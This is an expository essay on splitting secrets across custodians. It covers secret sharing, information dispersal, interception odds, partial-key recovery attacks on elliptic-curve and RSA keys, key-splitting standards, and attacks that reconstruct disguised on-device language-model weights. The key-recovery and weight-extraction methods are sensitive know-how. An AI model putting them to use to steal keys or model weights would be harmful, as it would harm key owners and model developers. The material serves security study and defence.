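Repetition in the file also remains visible, because site 1 receives another 57 wherever 42, 10, 5 occurs. Kapusta, Memmi and Noura (2017), in *An Efficient Keyless Fragmentation Algorithm for Data Protection*, plotted the bytes of text files from the French post office and found that the text's patterns were still visible in the dispersed pieces. Their algorithm removes these patterns by making each encoded value depend on the ones before it, starting from a random seed. The fragments averaged 7.99 bits of entropy per byte (a measure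 of how evenly byte values are spread, with a maximum of 8), compared with 5.35 for the original text. That rules out simple frequency analysis but doesn't prove secrecy, since a compressed file also scores close to 8 and anyone can decompress it.

Some dispersal codes leak far more than Rabin's. Many storage systems use a *systematic* code, which stores the data unchanged and adds extra pieces for repairs. With the file above, the five sites could hold 42, 10, 5, 57 and 82. Any three pieces would still restore the file, but each of the first three sites would have a third of it in plain form. The owner therefore cannot tell from a recovery threshold of three how much one or two pieces reveal.

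### Ramp schemes

George Blakley and Catherine Meadows introduced the *ramp scheme* in 1985, an intermediate method that mixes data with fewer random numbers than Shamir's scheme needs.

In the running example, suppose 42 and 10 are data and only the 5 is random. Any three pieces still restore everything, and a single piece reveals nothing because the random number masks it completely. But if the thief has the pieces from sites 1 and 3, he can cancel the random number by multiplying site 1's piece by nine and subtracting site 3's. From those pieces, 57 and 20, he learns that four times the first data number plus three times the second leaves a remainder of 4 modulo 97, which narrows the 9,409 possible pairs to 97.

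Shor, Yadgar and colleagues (2018), in *How to Best Share a Big Secret*, give the general trade-off. If a scheme has n pieces, tolerates the loss of any r and reveals nothing to a thief with any z, then each piece must be at least 1/(n − r − z) the size of the file. For five pieces that tolerate the loss of two, this gives:

| Method | Pieces that restore the file | Pieces that reveal nothing | Storage for one terabyte |
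|---|---|---|---|
| Information dispersal | 3 | 0 | 1.67 TB |
| Ramp scheme | 3 | 1 | 2.5 TB |
| Shamir's scheme | 3 | 2 | 5 TB |

### The odds of interception

Fragmentation protects a file only if the attacker fails to intercept enough pieces. That depends on guards, couriers and networks, so it cannot be proved mathematically. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme's protection rests essentially on how hard the fragments are to collect, and they treat keeping the fragments physically apart as outside the scope of their paper. Secret sharing also fails if the attacker gets enough shares, but the two methods differ in what happens when he gets fewer.

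Suppose a sender cuts a file into five equal fragments and sends each by a different route, and an eavesdropper has a 0.1 chance of intercepting each one, independently of the others. The probability that he gets the whole file is 0.1^5, or 0.00001. But the probability that he gets at least one fragment is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41, and each fragment contains a fifth of the file.

Using more routes doesn't reduce the average loss. The eavesdropper gets a tenth of the file on average whether the sender uses one route or fifty. With one route, he usually gets nothing but occasionally gets the whole file, while with fifty he almost always gets some of it and practically never all of it. Using more routes therefore helps the sender if part of the file is useless without the rest, but hurts if each part is valuable by itself, as in a list of informants.

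Sharing the file under a 5-of-5 threshold leaves the chance of losing everything at 0.00001, and in all other cases the eavesdropper learns nothing. Its drawback is that the recipient needs every share. If each route also has a 0.1 chance of failing to deliver, the message fails to get through with a probability of 0.41. A 3-of-5 threshold brings that down to 0.0086, which is the chance that at least three of the five routes fail:

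10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

The eavesdropper's chance of getting three or more shares is also 0.0086, about 860 times the chance of getting all five, as the 5-of-5 threshold requires. The same calculation gives the figures for dispersal and the ramp scheme.

| Method | Eavesdropper gets everything | Eavesdropper learns something | Recipient can't restore the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
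| Five fragments | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Dispersal, any 3 of 5 restore | 0.0086 | 0.41 | 0.0086 |
| Ramp scheme, 1 reveals nothing, 3 restore | 0.0086 | 0.081 | 0.0086 |
| 3-of-5 sharing | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 5-of-5 sharing | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

These are the odds for a single transmission. An attacker who can try repeatedly has better ones.

### One cause for every loss

All these figures assume that the routes fail independently. Suppose the five couriers work for one company, and there is a 0.01 chance that its dispatcher is working for the eavesdropper and hands him everything. The probability of losing the whole file is then

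0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.01001,

about a thousand times what it was. For 3-of-5 sharing it rises from 0.0086 to 0.018. A sixth courier from the same company lowers the first figure only from 0.01001 to 0.010001. Whatever the method, the risk can't fall below the chance that one person or one fault exposes all the pieces. To make full use of five routes that each fail one time in ten, the sender would need to keep that chance well below 1 in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify such a number for an administrator or a carrier.

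The published designs mostly take independence for granted. The definition of secrecy that Shor and colleagues use assumes separately secured machines, which they say different parties should own and manage. Their tests used up to 37 virtual servers in 14 regions and treated separate data centres as independent providers, although all of them belonged to Amazon. That is fine for measuring speed, but a customer who copied the set-up to protect a secret would be relying on one supplier. Kapusta and Memmi's 2018 design assumes that the storage providers don't know of one another and won't make the effort to cooperate. A weaker version uses a single provider, which the user tries to mislead by uploading the fragments from different accounts.

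Fragments can also be exposed together if they pass through one point on their way to separate places. In *Data Protection*, Memmi, Kapusta and colleagues (2016) warn against letting all the data enter and leave the fragmenting machine through a single port, because an observer outside that port would see the entire flow.

### From limited interception to proven secrecy

If the owner is confident that an attacker can intercept only some of the pieces, she can get more protection than fragmentation offers. In *Wire-tap channel II* (1984), Lawrence Ozarow and Aaron Wyner studied how to code K bits of data into N transmitted bits so that an intruder who reads a limited number of them learns as little as possible. They worked out the best possible trade-off between K, N, the number of bits he reads and his remaining uncertainty about the data. The intruder may choose which bits to read, so the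 result doesn't depend on a probability like the 0.1 above.

Their approach, *coset coding*, assigns many codewords to each message and has the sender pick one at random. For example, she can send a number from 0 to 7 using seven bits, numbered 1 to 7. She chooses a random pattern in which the positions of the 1s, written in binary and combined with XOR, give the message. For the message 5, she could set only bit 5, or bits 1 and 4, or bits 2 and 7. Every message has 16 such patterns. The recipient sees all seven bits and computes the XOR to recover the message.

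An intruder who reads any three of the seven bits learns nothing about the message. Whatever three bits he sees, exactly two of the 16 patterns for each message match them, so no message becomes more likely than before. Four bits can reveal part of the message, because the XOR of the bits at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 is its last binary digit.

If the sender had sent three data bits separately in the clear, each intercepted bit would have revealed a third of the message. The random choice prevents this. Goldreich and Ron (1997) point out in *A Probabilistic Error-Correcting Scheme* that a code in which a few bits reveal nothing can't be deterministic. If each message had only one codeword, the codewords for two different messages would differ in some position, and an intruder who read that position could tell the two apart. This applies to every form of cutting and dispersal that adds no randomness.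 Goldreich and Ron's own code can also correct transmission errors, while any constant fraction of its bits reveals nothing. El Rouayheb and Soljanin (2008) showed in *On Wiretap Networks II* that coset coding at the source also protects data in networks whose nodes mix packets together, against an eavesdropper who taps a limited number of links of his choice.

An attacker on a route may also alter the messages on it. In *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (1993), Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork, Orli Waarts and Moti Yung worked out how many routes the sender then needs, whatever the attacker's computing power. If the attacker can only listen on t routes, t + 1 routes are enough, because the sender can use XOR sharing. If the attacker can also alter messages on those t routes, the sender needs 3t + 1 routes when the recipient can't reply, and 2t + 1 when the recipient can. Five routes are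 therefore enough to withstand listening on four routes, tampering on two if the recipient can reply, or tampering on one if the recipient can't. In *Secure Communication in Minimal Connectivity Models* (2000), Franklin and Wright proved that accepting a small chance of failure doesn't reduce the requirement of 2t + 1 on ordinary routes.

The case of a single tamperer shows why a reply helps. With three routes, the sender could use a 2-of-3 threshold, where the shares are points on a straight line. If one share is false, the three points don't line up, but any two of them still define a line. Without a reply, the recipient can't tell which pair is genuine. A fourth route would also let him identify the false share, just as extra shares expose a lying custodian.

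If the recipient can send messages too, three routes are enough. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission in Two Rounds* (Spini and Zémor, 2016) presents a comparatively simple method in which the recipient sends first. He draws two random lines and sends three points from each, one per route. Suppose one line is 20 + 7x modulo 97, with the values 27, 34 and 41, and the attacker on route 2 changes the 34 to 44. The sender draws a line through the first two values she received and calculates its value at x = 0, which is 2 × 27 − 44 = 10. She adds this 10 to her secret to mask it, so if the secret is 42, she sends 52 over all three routes. The attacker can read the 52 but can't falsify it, because the recipient accepts the value that arrives on most of the routes.

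The recipient doesn't know the mask yet, since the line he drew has the value 20 at zero. So the sender also announces 27 − 2 × 44 + 41 = −20, which would be 0 if nobody had altered the values, and publishes the three values she received for the other line. If the attacker altered that other line too, the recipient compares the published values with the ones he sent and sees that route 2 is corrupt. He can then work out from the −20 that the value on this route rose by 10, so the mask was 54 − 44 = 10 and the secret is 42. If the attacker altered only one line, the sender publishes the values for the altered line and uses the unaltered one for the mask.

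The attacker learns nothing from these announcements, because he already knew what he had changed, and the one true value he saw, 34, is compatible with every possible mask. The drawback is extra traffic: for long messages over a large number of routes n, Spini and Zémor's best version sends about 5n bits for each bit of the secret.

Both results depend on the assumed limit on the attacker. If he has bribed the dispatcher and sees all the routes, the coding gives no protection.

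### What fragmentation does well

The most durable advantage of fragmentation is that it needs little extra storage. Plain cutting adds nothing to the size of a file, and dispersal adds only as much redundancy as the owner wants for protection against loss.

The case for its speed has weakened. In a 2017 survey, Kapusta and Memmi compared published benchmarks and found XOR sharing fastest and Shamir's scheme slowest. Dispersal was faster than combinations of encryption and error correction when recovery needed up to about ten pieces, and slower when it needed more. In 2018 they reported that their own algorithm was up to 50 per cent faster than the best alternative with two storage providers, and up to 40 per cent faster with three. They tested Java programs on a laptop, and the best alternative used RC4, a cipher they acknowledged was obsolete.

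Shor and colleagues reported very different results that same year. On a server with special processor instructions for the AES cipher, one thread encrypted 3,380 megabytes a second, and encryption followed by error correction encoded data faster than any secret sharing scheme they tried. Their Java version of the same combination was about 14 times slower than their C++ version, which suggests that speed comparisons in Java are a poor guide to the methods themselves. When they wrote data to 13 or more servers around the world, the differences between the methods disappeared because the network limited the speed of all of them.

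Fragmentation still saves the owner from generating random data. The fastest source of true random numbers that Shor and colleagues tested produced 55 megabytes a second, so generating the two terabytes needed for a 3-of-5 sharing of a one-terabyte file would take about ten hours. A generator based on AES would take ten minutes, but the secrecy would then be only computational. Ten hours may be acceptable for an archive that is written once, and a 32-byte key needs only 64 random bytes, so their conclusion that true random numbers are too slow for any practical system is too sweeping.

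Fragmentation also works without an encryption key, which the owner could lose or a thief could steal. Instead, the owner keeps a map of where the fragments are and how they fit together. The owner must still guard this small map, which Kapusta and colleagues compare in importance to a key. Losing it is less serious than losing a key, though. POTSHARDS, an archive system built to last for decades, attaches hints to each piece about where related pieces are, and only one hint in four is right. The owner can recover everything through a slow search, while a thief would need access to many more sites than usual.

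Fragmentation is most useful on top of encryption. Memmi and colleagues recommend combining them because, over the years, too many people may learn a key, and someone may steal it. A thief with the key still needs the encrypted file. If he has only part of it, how much he can read depends on how the owner split it. If she split it into four consecutive quarters, he can read about a quarter of the file with the key and one fragment. If she assigned the bytes to the four fragments in turn, as Delta-4 did, one fragment gives him only 4 of the 16 bytes in each block of a modern cipher, and he would have to guess the other 96 bits to decrypt a single block. *All-or-nothing transforms* serve the same purpose by encoding the file so that no part can be read without the whole. Fragmentation adds little, however, if the administrator who manages the key can also log in to the storage sites.

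## What part of a signing key reveals

A 128-bit symmetric key, the kind that encrypts a file or a backup, has 2^128 possible values. If the owner gives half of it to each of two custodians, either one has only 64 bits left to guess. Each known bit halves the number of candidates, so this cuts the work by a factor of 2^64. At 10^18 guesses a second, the search takes 18 seconds instead of ten trillion years. A thousand machines that each test a billion keys a second would take seven months to search the remaining 64 bits.

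The custodian also needs a way to recognise the right key. For an encrypted file, it is enough that the decrypted output starts with something familiar, such as a file header. He can check each guess at a signing key against the public key, which also gives him ways to shorten the search.

### Elliptic-curve keys

An attacker can find a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in only about 2^128 steps by searching from both ends at once. In the small example from Feldman's scheme, the key is 42 and the public key is 16^42, which is 25 modulo 389. Trying the exponents one by one could take 97 attempts. Instead, the attacker writes the key as 10a + b and makes a table of the ten powers from 16^0 to 16^9, which are 1, 16, 256, 206, 184, 221, 35, 171, 13 and 208. He then divides the public key by 16^10 repeatedly, which gives 164, 80, 58 and 256. The fourth result, 256, is in the table as 16^2, so a is 4,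 b is 2 and the key is 42.

The table and the divisions each take about as many steps as the square root of the number of candidates. For a full-size key the table would be impossibly large, but John Pollard's kangaroo method needs almost no memory. De Micheli and Heninger (2024), in *Survey: Recovering cryptographic keys from partial information, by example*, illustrate the method with a key that the attacker knows is between 5,120 and 5,375. The attacker makes two series of jumps, in which the length of each jump depends only on the value just reached. One series starts from the exponent 5,248 and reaches 5,271. The other starts from the public key, whose exponent is unknown, and lands on the same value after moving forward by 54. The key is therefore 5,271 − 54, or 5,217.

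The method works whenever the missing bits are consecutive, and the number of steps depends only on how many are missing. A thief with half of a 256-bit key lacks 128 bits and needs about 2^64 steps. If the owner cuts the key into five equal fragments, the work falls as follows, again assuming a thousand machines that each do a billion steps a second.

| Fragments stolen | Bits missing | Steps | Time | Steps with as many 5-of-5 shares |
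|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 2^128 | 10^19 years | 2^128 |
| 1 | 205 | 2^102 | 200 billion years | 2^128 |
| 2 | 154 | 2^77 | 4,200 years | 2^128 |
| 3 | 102 | 2^51 | 43 minutes | 2^128 |
| 4 | 51 | 2^26 | under a millisecond | 2^128 |

The rows for one, two and three stolen fragments assume that the missing bits are consecutive, which depends on which fragments the thief has. The last column follows from Shamir's proof. A thief with four of five shares has 1,024 bits, four times the length of the key, but still faces the same search as anyone who has only the public key.

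De Micheli and Heninger estimate that an amateur can recover 64 to 80 missing bits with the kangaroo method, and a better-equipped attacker somewhat more. Most thieves who have half of a key therefore can't recover the rest, though one who can pay for a thousand machines can. A thief who has four fifths of the key can recover the rest with a laptop.

Dealing the bits out in turn makes the half key safer because it scatters the gaps. De Micheli and Heninger describe recovering several separate gaps as an open problem in practice, because the kangaroo method needs a single gap. The table method still works, since the attacker can divide the unknown bits into any two groups. But with half the key missing, the table has 2^64 entries, which take up about 300 exabytes at 16 bytes each, and a smaller table makes the search much longer. With only a fifth of the key missing, the table fits into one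 gigabyte.

Elliptic-curve signatures can also reveal the key through the nonce, a secret random number that the signer draws for each signature under the ECDSA standard. Anyone who learns one whole nonce can calculate the key from that signature. According to De Micheli and Heninger, an attacker can also recover a 256-bit key from the top four bits of each nonce in about 70 signatures, or the top three bits in about 95. That is 280 or 285 bits in total, slightly more than the length of the key. These leaks come from the machine that signs, so dividing the stored key doesn't prevent them.

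### RSA keys

An RSA public key consists of a modulus N, which is the product of two secret primes p and q, and a public exponent e. The private exponent d satisfies

ed = 1 + k(p − 1)(q − 1)

for some whole number k smaller than e. Anyone who finds p can calculate everything else. With a 2,048-bit modulus, each prime has 1,024 bits.

Coppersmith (1997), in *Small Solutions to Polynomial Equations, and Low Exponent RSA Vulnerabilities*, showed that the top half of the bits of p is enough to factor N. The other 512 bits would take up to 2^512 guesses, but his method doesn't guess them. Suppose N is 1,530,643 and the thief knows that p is 1010 + x, with x between 0 and 9. For the right x, the numbers x(x + 1010), x + 1010 and N are all multiples of p, and so is any combination of them, such as

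3x(x + 1010) − 3031(x + 1010) + 2N = 3x² − x − 24.

For x from 0 to 9, the right-hand side is between −24 and 210. The only multiple of p in that range is 0, so 3x² − x − 24 = 0, which gives x = 3. The primes are 1013 and 1511.

Here he could have tried all ten values, but in a real key x has hundreds of bits, and a procedure called *lattice reduction* finds the multipliers (3, −3031 and 2 in the example). The simplest version recovers up to a third of the bits of p almost instantly, and larger lattices raise the limit to nearly half. The known bits must be consecutive, but they can also be the bottom half, and the size of e doesn't matter.

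Boneh, Durfee and Frankel (1998) proved in *An attack on RSA given a small fraction of the private key bits* that the lowest quarter of the private exponent's bits is enough if e is small. The thief tries every k below e, which is at most 65,536 values for most keys because they use e = 65,537. For each k, the equation above turns the low bits of d into the low bits of p + q, and from those and N he gets the low bits of p. Coppersmith's method then recovers the rest of p. If p and q agreed in many of their low bits, there would be too many candidates for p, but that is unlikely with random primes. For larger exponents the thief needs more of d. If e is a prime between N^(1/4) and N^(1/2), the attack by Boneh and colleagues needs half the bits of d.

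The top half of d, by contrast, doesn't help an attacker, because he can already estimate it from the public key. With N = 1,530,643 and e = 3, k is 1 or 2, and dividing kN by 3 gives estimates of about 510,000 and 1,020,000, the second of which is close to the true d of 1,018,747.

### The redundancy in a stored key

RSA software normally stores more than d. The common PKCS #1 format also contains p, q, the remainders of d modulo p − 1 and q − 1 (called dp and dq) and the inverse of q modulo p, which together make signing about four times as fast. Any one of these six secret numbers is enough to calculate the other five. For a 2,048-bit key, the file is about 1,190 bytes in binary form, and the numbers are in a fixed order. If the owner cuts it into five consecutive fragments of 238 bytes, the custodians receive the following.

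| Fragment | Main contents | Reveals the whole key? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most of N, which is public | No |
| 2 | e and the top 78 per cent of d | Yes |
| 3 | All of p | Yes |
| 4 | All of dp | Yes |
| 5 | All of the inverse of q | Yes |

The second custodian has the hardest task. He learns nothing new from the top half of d, but from the next 28 per cent he can work out about 570 leading bits of p + q and therefore of p, which is more than the 512 he needs. Four of the five custodians can each sign alone, so the owner would have been safer with one custodian.

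Scattering the bits protects RSA keys less than it protects elliptic-curve keys. Heninger and Shacham (2009), in *Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits*, recovered keys from a random 27 per cent of the bits of p, q, d, dp and dq. They were studying cold boot attacks, in which a thief reads a computer's memory shortly after the machine loses power, when some bits have already decayed.

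The method starts from the last digit. If N = p × q = 1,530,643, the last digits of p and q must multiply to a number ending in 3, so if p ends in 3, q ends in 1. If p ends in 13, q must end in 11, since 13 × 11 = 143. Each digit the thief knows in one number limits the possible digits of the other, and the thief can discard a guess as soon as it contradicts a known digit.

In binary, there are 32 ways to fill in the next bit of all five numbers. If he knows a fraction δ of the bits, each number has on average 2 − δ possible values for its next bit. Four equations connect the five numbers, and each rules out half of the combinations. A wrong partial key therefore has on average

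(2 − δ)⁵ / 16

continuations. This equals 1 when δ is 0.259. Above that value wrong guesses die out, and below it they multiply until the search becomes unmanageable.

The analysis assumes a small e, randomly placed bits, and wrong guesses that behave like random ones. Heninger and Shacham could not prove the last assumption, but their experiments support it. Of 900,000 runs with at least 27 per cent of the bits, only one exceeded their limit of a million candidates at once. They also list 42 per cent as enough when the thief has bits of only p, q and d, and 57 per cent when he has bits of only p and q. The 57 per cent figure is slightly too low, because their own formula gives 58.6 per cent.

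If the owner scatters the bits of a stored key at random among five custodians, any two can combine their 40 per cent to recover the whole key, which takes about a second for a 2,048-bit key. One custodian's 20 per cent is too little for the same method to work, but that doesn't prove the key is safe, and Heninger and Shacham suspected that better methods exist. De Micheli and Heninger warn against using the fraction of bits that known methods need to decide how much protection a key needs.

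An owner can remove the redundancy by storing only p. If a thief then gets bits from many scattered positions in p, there is no known efficient way to find the rest, but half of p in one continuous block is still enough to find it.

### Results since 2025

Recent work hasn't lowered these figures for ordinary keys. *Private Key Sieves for Improved Attacks on RSA* (Hittmeir, 2026) reduces the guessing for a thief who has too few low bits of d and must guess the rest. When p + q is divided by a small prime, only about half of the remainders are possible. In the running example, dividing by 7 can leave only 1, 3, 4 or 6, and the actual sum, 2,524, leaves 4. Combining the primes from 3 to 37 cuts 2^40 guesses by a factor of 200 to 2,000, but each remaining guess still takes a lattice reduction.

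Hittmeir builds on an attack in Blömer and May's *New Partial Key Exposure Attacks on RSA* that works for much larger public exponents. With e = 65,537, that attack needs slightly more than half of d, so the attack by Boneh and colleagues, which needs only a quarter, remains better. An unusually long e can even make matters worse for the owner. *Approximate Divisor Multiples*, by May, Nowakowski and Sarkar, describes an attack that needs only a third of the bits of both dp and dq when e is about N^(1/12), which is roughly 170 bits for a 2,048-bit modulus. For small e, known attacks need half the bits of either one.

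Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2025) and Jimenez Urroz (2026, *A new attack to RSA with small private exponent and partial information*) attack RSA keys whose private exponent d is unusually short. Neither attack applies to keys with the public exponent e = 65,537, because their d is nearly as long as the modulus N.

Replacing RSA with newer signature schemes won't necessarily prevent an attacker from recovering a key from part of it. May (2022) reports that, contrary to what most people had assumed, keys can also be recovered efficiently from partial information in several schemes designed to resist quantum computers, including lattice-based ones.

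### Fragments without labels

Hiding which part of the key each fragment comes from hardly slows a thief down if the key is split into a few large fragments. Suppose he has four of the five fragments of an elliptic-curve key but knows neither their order nor which one is missing. One machine can try all 120 possible arrangements, at about 2^26 steps each, in around six seconds total. A thief with half a symmetric key has only two possibilities to try, which doubles his work.

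RSA fragments are even easier to identify. The third custodian's 238-byte fragment contains all 128 bytes of p, and he can find them by checking which of the fragment's 111 runs of 128 consecutive bytes divides N.

The defence is much stronger if the owner splits the key bit by bit in a secret random pattern. There are about 2^252 ways to choose 128 positions out of 256, far too many to try. But the owner then has to store the pattern secretly and draw a new one for each key. If she builds one fixed pattern into her software, anyone with a copy of the software can find it. A random pattern takes about 252 bits to describe, while a random mask takes 256 and comes with a proof of secrecy, so an owner who can keep the pattern safe gains almost nothing by using it instead of a mask.

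### The split-knowledge rule

Key management standards rule out plain halves by requiring *split knowledge*. The US standards institute NIST defines this in SP 800-57 Part 1 (revision 5, 2020) to mean that if recovering a key takes k components, any k − 1 of them must reveal nothing about it except possibly its length. XOR sharing and Shamir's scheme meet this requirement, but information dispersal doesn't. A ramp scheme in which three pieces restore the key and a single piece reveals nothing also fails, because two pieces together reveal something.

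FIPS 140-3 (2019), the US standard for devices and programs that handle keys, takes its requirements from the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The ISO/IEC definition is looser because it requires only that components *individually* give no knowledge of the key, which the same ramp scheme would satisfy. At the two highest of the standard's four security levels, an unencrypted secret key may enter or leave a device only as two or more such components, and the device must separately check the identity of each person who handles one.

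The payment card industry's PIN Security Requirements (version 3.1, 2021) are the most explicit. They cover the keys that protect cardholders' PINs, and they require that nobody holding some of a key's components can determine any bit of the key without the rest. One way to meet this requirement is to form the key by XORing components that are each as long as the key. The rules forbid joining components end to end, such as two 8-digit hexadecimal halves that form a 16-digit key. Either custodian could find the other half by trying at most 2^32 possibilities, which takes about four seconds at a billion per second. The rules also allow recognised threshold schemes, such as Shamir's. If any two of three shares recover the key, no custodian may know, or ever have known, more than one share.

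## What part of a model is worth

A thief who has four fifths of an elliptic-curve key can calculate the rest on a laptop. Nobody knows how to calculate a model's missing weights, because they don't follow from the others. But the thief doesn't need the exact weights, only a copy that answers nearly as well as the original. The value of a fragment therefore depends on how well the incomplete model works and what it costs to repair, both of which depend on how the owner split the model.

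### Layers, slices and bits

A language model sends each token through a stack of layers, 80 of them in the largest Llama 2 model. Each layer calculates a correction, adds it to the numbers it received and passes on the sum. The path that carries those numbers past the calculation unchanged is a *skip connection*. It limits the damage from a missing layer, because the next layer still receives numbers in roughly the form it was trained to process, minus one correction.

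Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from open models such as Llama 2 and briefly retrained what remained. Scores on question-answering tests hardly fell until a large share of the layers was gone, up to half in some models. These tests may miss damage to longer answers. Even so, if five custodians each hold 16 consecutive layers of an 80-layer model, a thief who lacks only layers 49 to 64 can probably get a usable model with a little retraining. A thief who lacks the first 16 is worse off, because it was mainly the deeper layers that could be removed with little loss.

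An owner can also slice every matrix, giving each custodian some columns of one matrix and the matching rows of the next. Each custodian then holds a narrower network with the full number of layers. Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, shrank a model with 15 billion weights to 8 billion and 4 billion. Retraining took up to 40 times fewer tokens than training models of those sizes from scratch. But they chose which parts to drop and used the full model to teach the smaller ones. A thief has to take the slices he can get, and can learn from the full model only by querying it.

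The last option is to split every weight, so that one custodian gets the leading bits and another the rest. Suppose all weights lie between −1 and 1 and each is stored in eight bits, as one of 256 evenly spaced values. The code 10110010, or 178, then means (178 − 128)/128 = 0.39. A thief with the first four bits, 1011, knows the weight lies between 0.375 and 0.492. If he guesses the middle, he is off by 0.04. A thief with the last four bits, 0010, has 16 candidates spread evenly from −0.98 to 0.89 and can't tell whether the weight is positive.

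One custodian therefore holds a low-precision copy of the whole model, while the other's half is nearly worthless alone. Engineers make such copies on purpose when they *quantise* a model, or store its weights in fewer bits to save memory. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect on OPT, a model from Meta with 175 billion weights, in terms of perplexity (how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better). Simple rounding to four bits raised the perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, but rounding to three bits raised it to more than 7,000. The paper's method kept it at 8.68 with three bits, because it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error. A thief with only the leading bits can't do that, because he doesn't know the errors. His copy is only as good as simple rounding would make it, so the better published results overstate its value.

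The storage format matters too. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, the first eight bits give only a weight's sign and its size to within a factor of four. Some newer models use fewer bits. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with most of its weights stored at little more than four bits each. The first half of such a weight is two bits, which give its sign and whether its size is in the upper or lower part of the range.

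A thief can also estimate the missing weights from a public model. Many developers start from one and fine-tune it on private data, which changes most weights only slightly, so the public model provides a good guess for every weight the thief lacks. This method has defeated a class of designs for protecting models on users' own devices.

### Partly shielded models

A company that puts its model on a customer's phone or computer must assume the customer might steal it. The device may have a trusted execution environment, but this is much slower than the graphics processor (GPU) and has little memory. Designers have therefore tried to keep a small part of the model in the trusted environment and the rest in ordinary memory, where the GPU can use it and the customer can read it.

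Early designs kept selected layers inside a trusted execution environment. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested several of these designs and found them less safe than their designers believed, because an attacker could combine the exposed layers with a public model. The best place to split the model also varied with the model and dataset. They proposed choosing the split before training, so that everything the model learns from the private data is stored in the protected part.

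Other designs put all the large matrices outside the protected area but disguise them. The GPU multiplies the user's data by a disguised matrix, and the protected area corrects the result. The disguise has to be simple enough to remove with little computation. A mask of independent random numbers, as with the safe code, would keep the exposed matrix from revealing anything useful, but the correction would then be another full matrix multiplication, so the protected area might as well do the original one.

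That rules out perfect secrecy. *ArrowCloak*, the best known of these designs, hides the nearly 590,000 weights of a 768-by-768 matrix with about 3,000 secret numbers, far fewer than perfect secrecy requires. At best, it could have made the weights impractical to recover.

*Game of Arrows* (Pengli Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke five widely used designs for protecting model weights and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak. The five designs reorder the columns of a weight matrix and change their lengths, but leave their directions alone. Fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either, so Wang and colleagues could identify each column by comparing its direction with those in the public model. They then estimated the lengths with a small amount of data. ArrowCloak changes each column's direction by adding some multiple of a secret mask. Against it, the same attack did little better than one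 that can only query the model.

ArrowCloak's weakness is that it adds a multiple of the same mask to every column. Suppose a private column is (3, 4, 1) and the matching column in the public model is (3.1, 3.9, 1.1). ArrowCloak doubles the private column and adds 5 along the third axis, which gives (6, 8, 7). This no longer points the same way as the public column. But a thief who knows that all masks lie along the third axis can ignore that coordinate, and (6, 8) still points almost the same way as (3.1, 3.9).

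In a real matrix the mask direction isn't one of the axes, but it still stands out because all the columns share it. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used this to find the right position for 99.92 to 100 per cent of the columns in six fine-tuned models. The attack needs the public model and the disguised weights, but no queries or training data. Three reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of test inputs. Two reconstructed image generators were less exact, producing the right main subject but different details. For BERT, a small language model, the whole attack took under 12 seconds.

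Wang and colleagues had also argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as *learning with errors*, a problem about noisy linear equations that cryptographers believe is intractable. To prove that, they would have had to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. Instead they rewrote ArrowCloak's own equation in the same form, which doesn't make it any harder to solve. Liu and colleagues list further faults, including that the rounding introduces a factor the equation doesn't account for and that the quantities involved lack the independence that learning with errors requires. BERT passed every statistical check that Wang and colleagues had proposed, but it was one of the models whose columns the attack placed without error.

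An obvious repair is to use more mask directions. Liu and colleagues tried up to 512 on a BERT model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative:

| Mask directions | Correction work, compared with running all the matrices inside | Answers that match the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.05% |

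The attack still identified nearly every column in all these cases. The copies get worse because the thief can't separate the private weights from the mask along each mask direction and has to use the public weights there instead. With 512 directions his copy does no better than a coin toss, but the protected area then does as much arithmetic as if it ran the matrices itself. The work figures are operation counts; Liu and colleagues did not time the operations on real hardware.

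Other designs share ArrowCloak's problem. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed seven published designs and found that they all disguise a matrix with some mix of four operations: reordering columns, rescaling columns, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a mask with few directions. They proved that any computationally practical combination of these operations, in any order and with any number of repeats, is equivalent to applying each one once. Repeating or recombining them therefore doesn't produce a new kind of protection, and all four leak column directions.

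Several designs change the disguise every few rounds so that an observer can't accumulate information about one fixed mask. Their attack exploits this precaution. Because the underlying weights stay the same, it can strip off the masks by comparing four differently disguised copies. Share refresh doesn't have this problem because old and new shares use independent random polynomials, so a thief with too few shares from each round learns nothing by comparing them.

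Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy comes within five percentage points of the original's. They report making close copies of models protected by the earlier designs, using at most 1 per cent as much labelled data as the original training set. They then add two operations that mix columns and rows, which reduce the attack's average success to that of an attacker with no access to the weights. They tested this defence only against their existing attack, a kind of test ArrowCloak had also passed, and they do not claim it is secure in general.

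All these experiments used small models, of at most 1.5 billion weights, that were derived from a known public model. If a developer trains a large model from scratch and publishes nothing similar, the thief has nothing to match the columns against. The part of Zhou and colleagues' attack that strips off the low-dimensional masks would still work, because it compares disguised copies with one another.

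### Unextractable Protocol Models

In a partly shielded model, the attacker sees nearly everything at once. The company Pluralis Research has worked on the opposite case, in which each participant sees a small part but can obtain more parts later. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that strangers pool their computers to train a large model and share the income from running it. Anyone who had all the weights could run the model without paying the others, so no participant may ever have a full set, though the code and data can be public.

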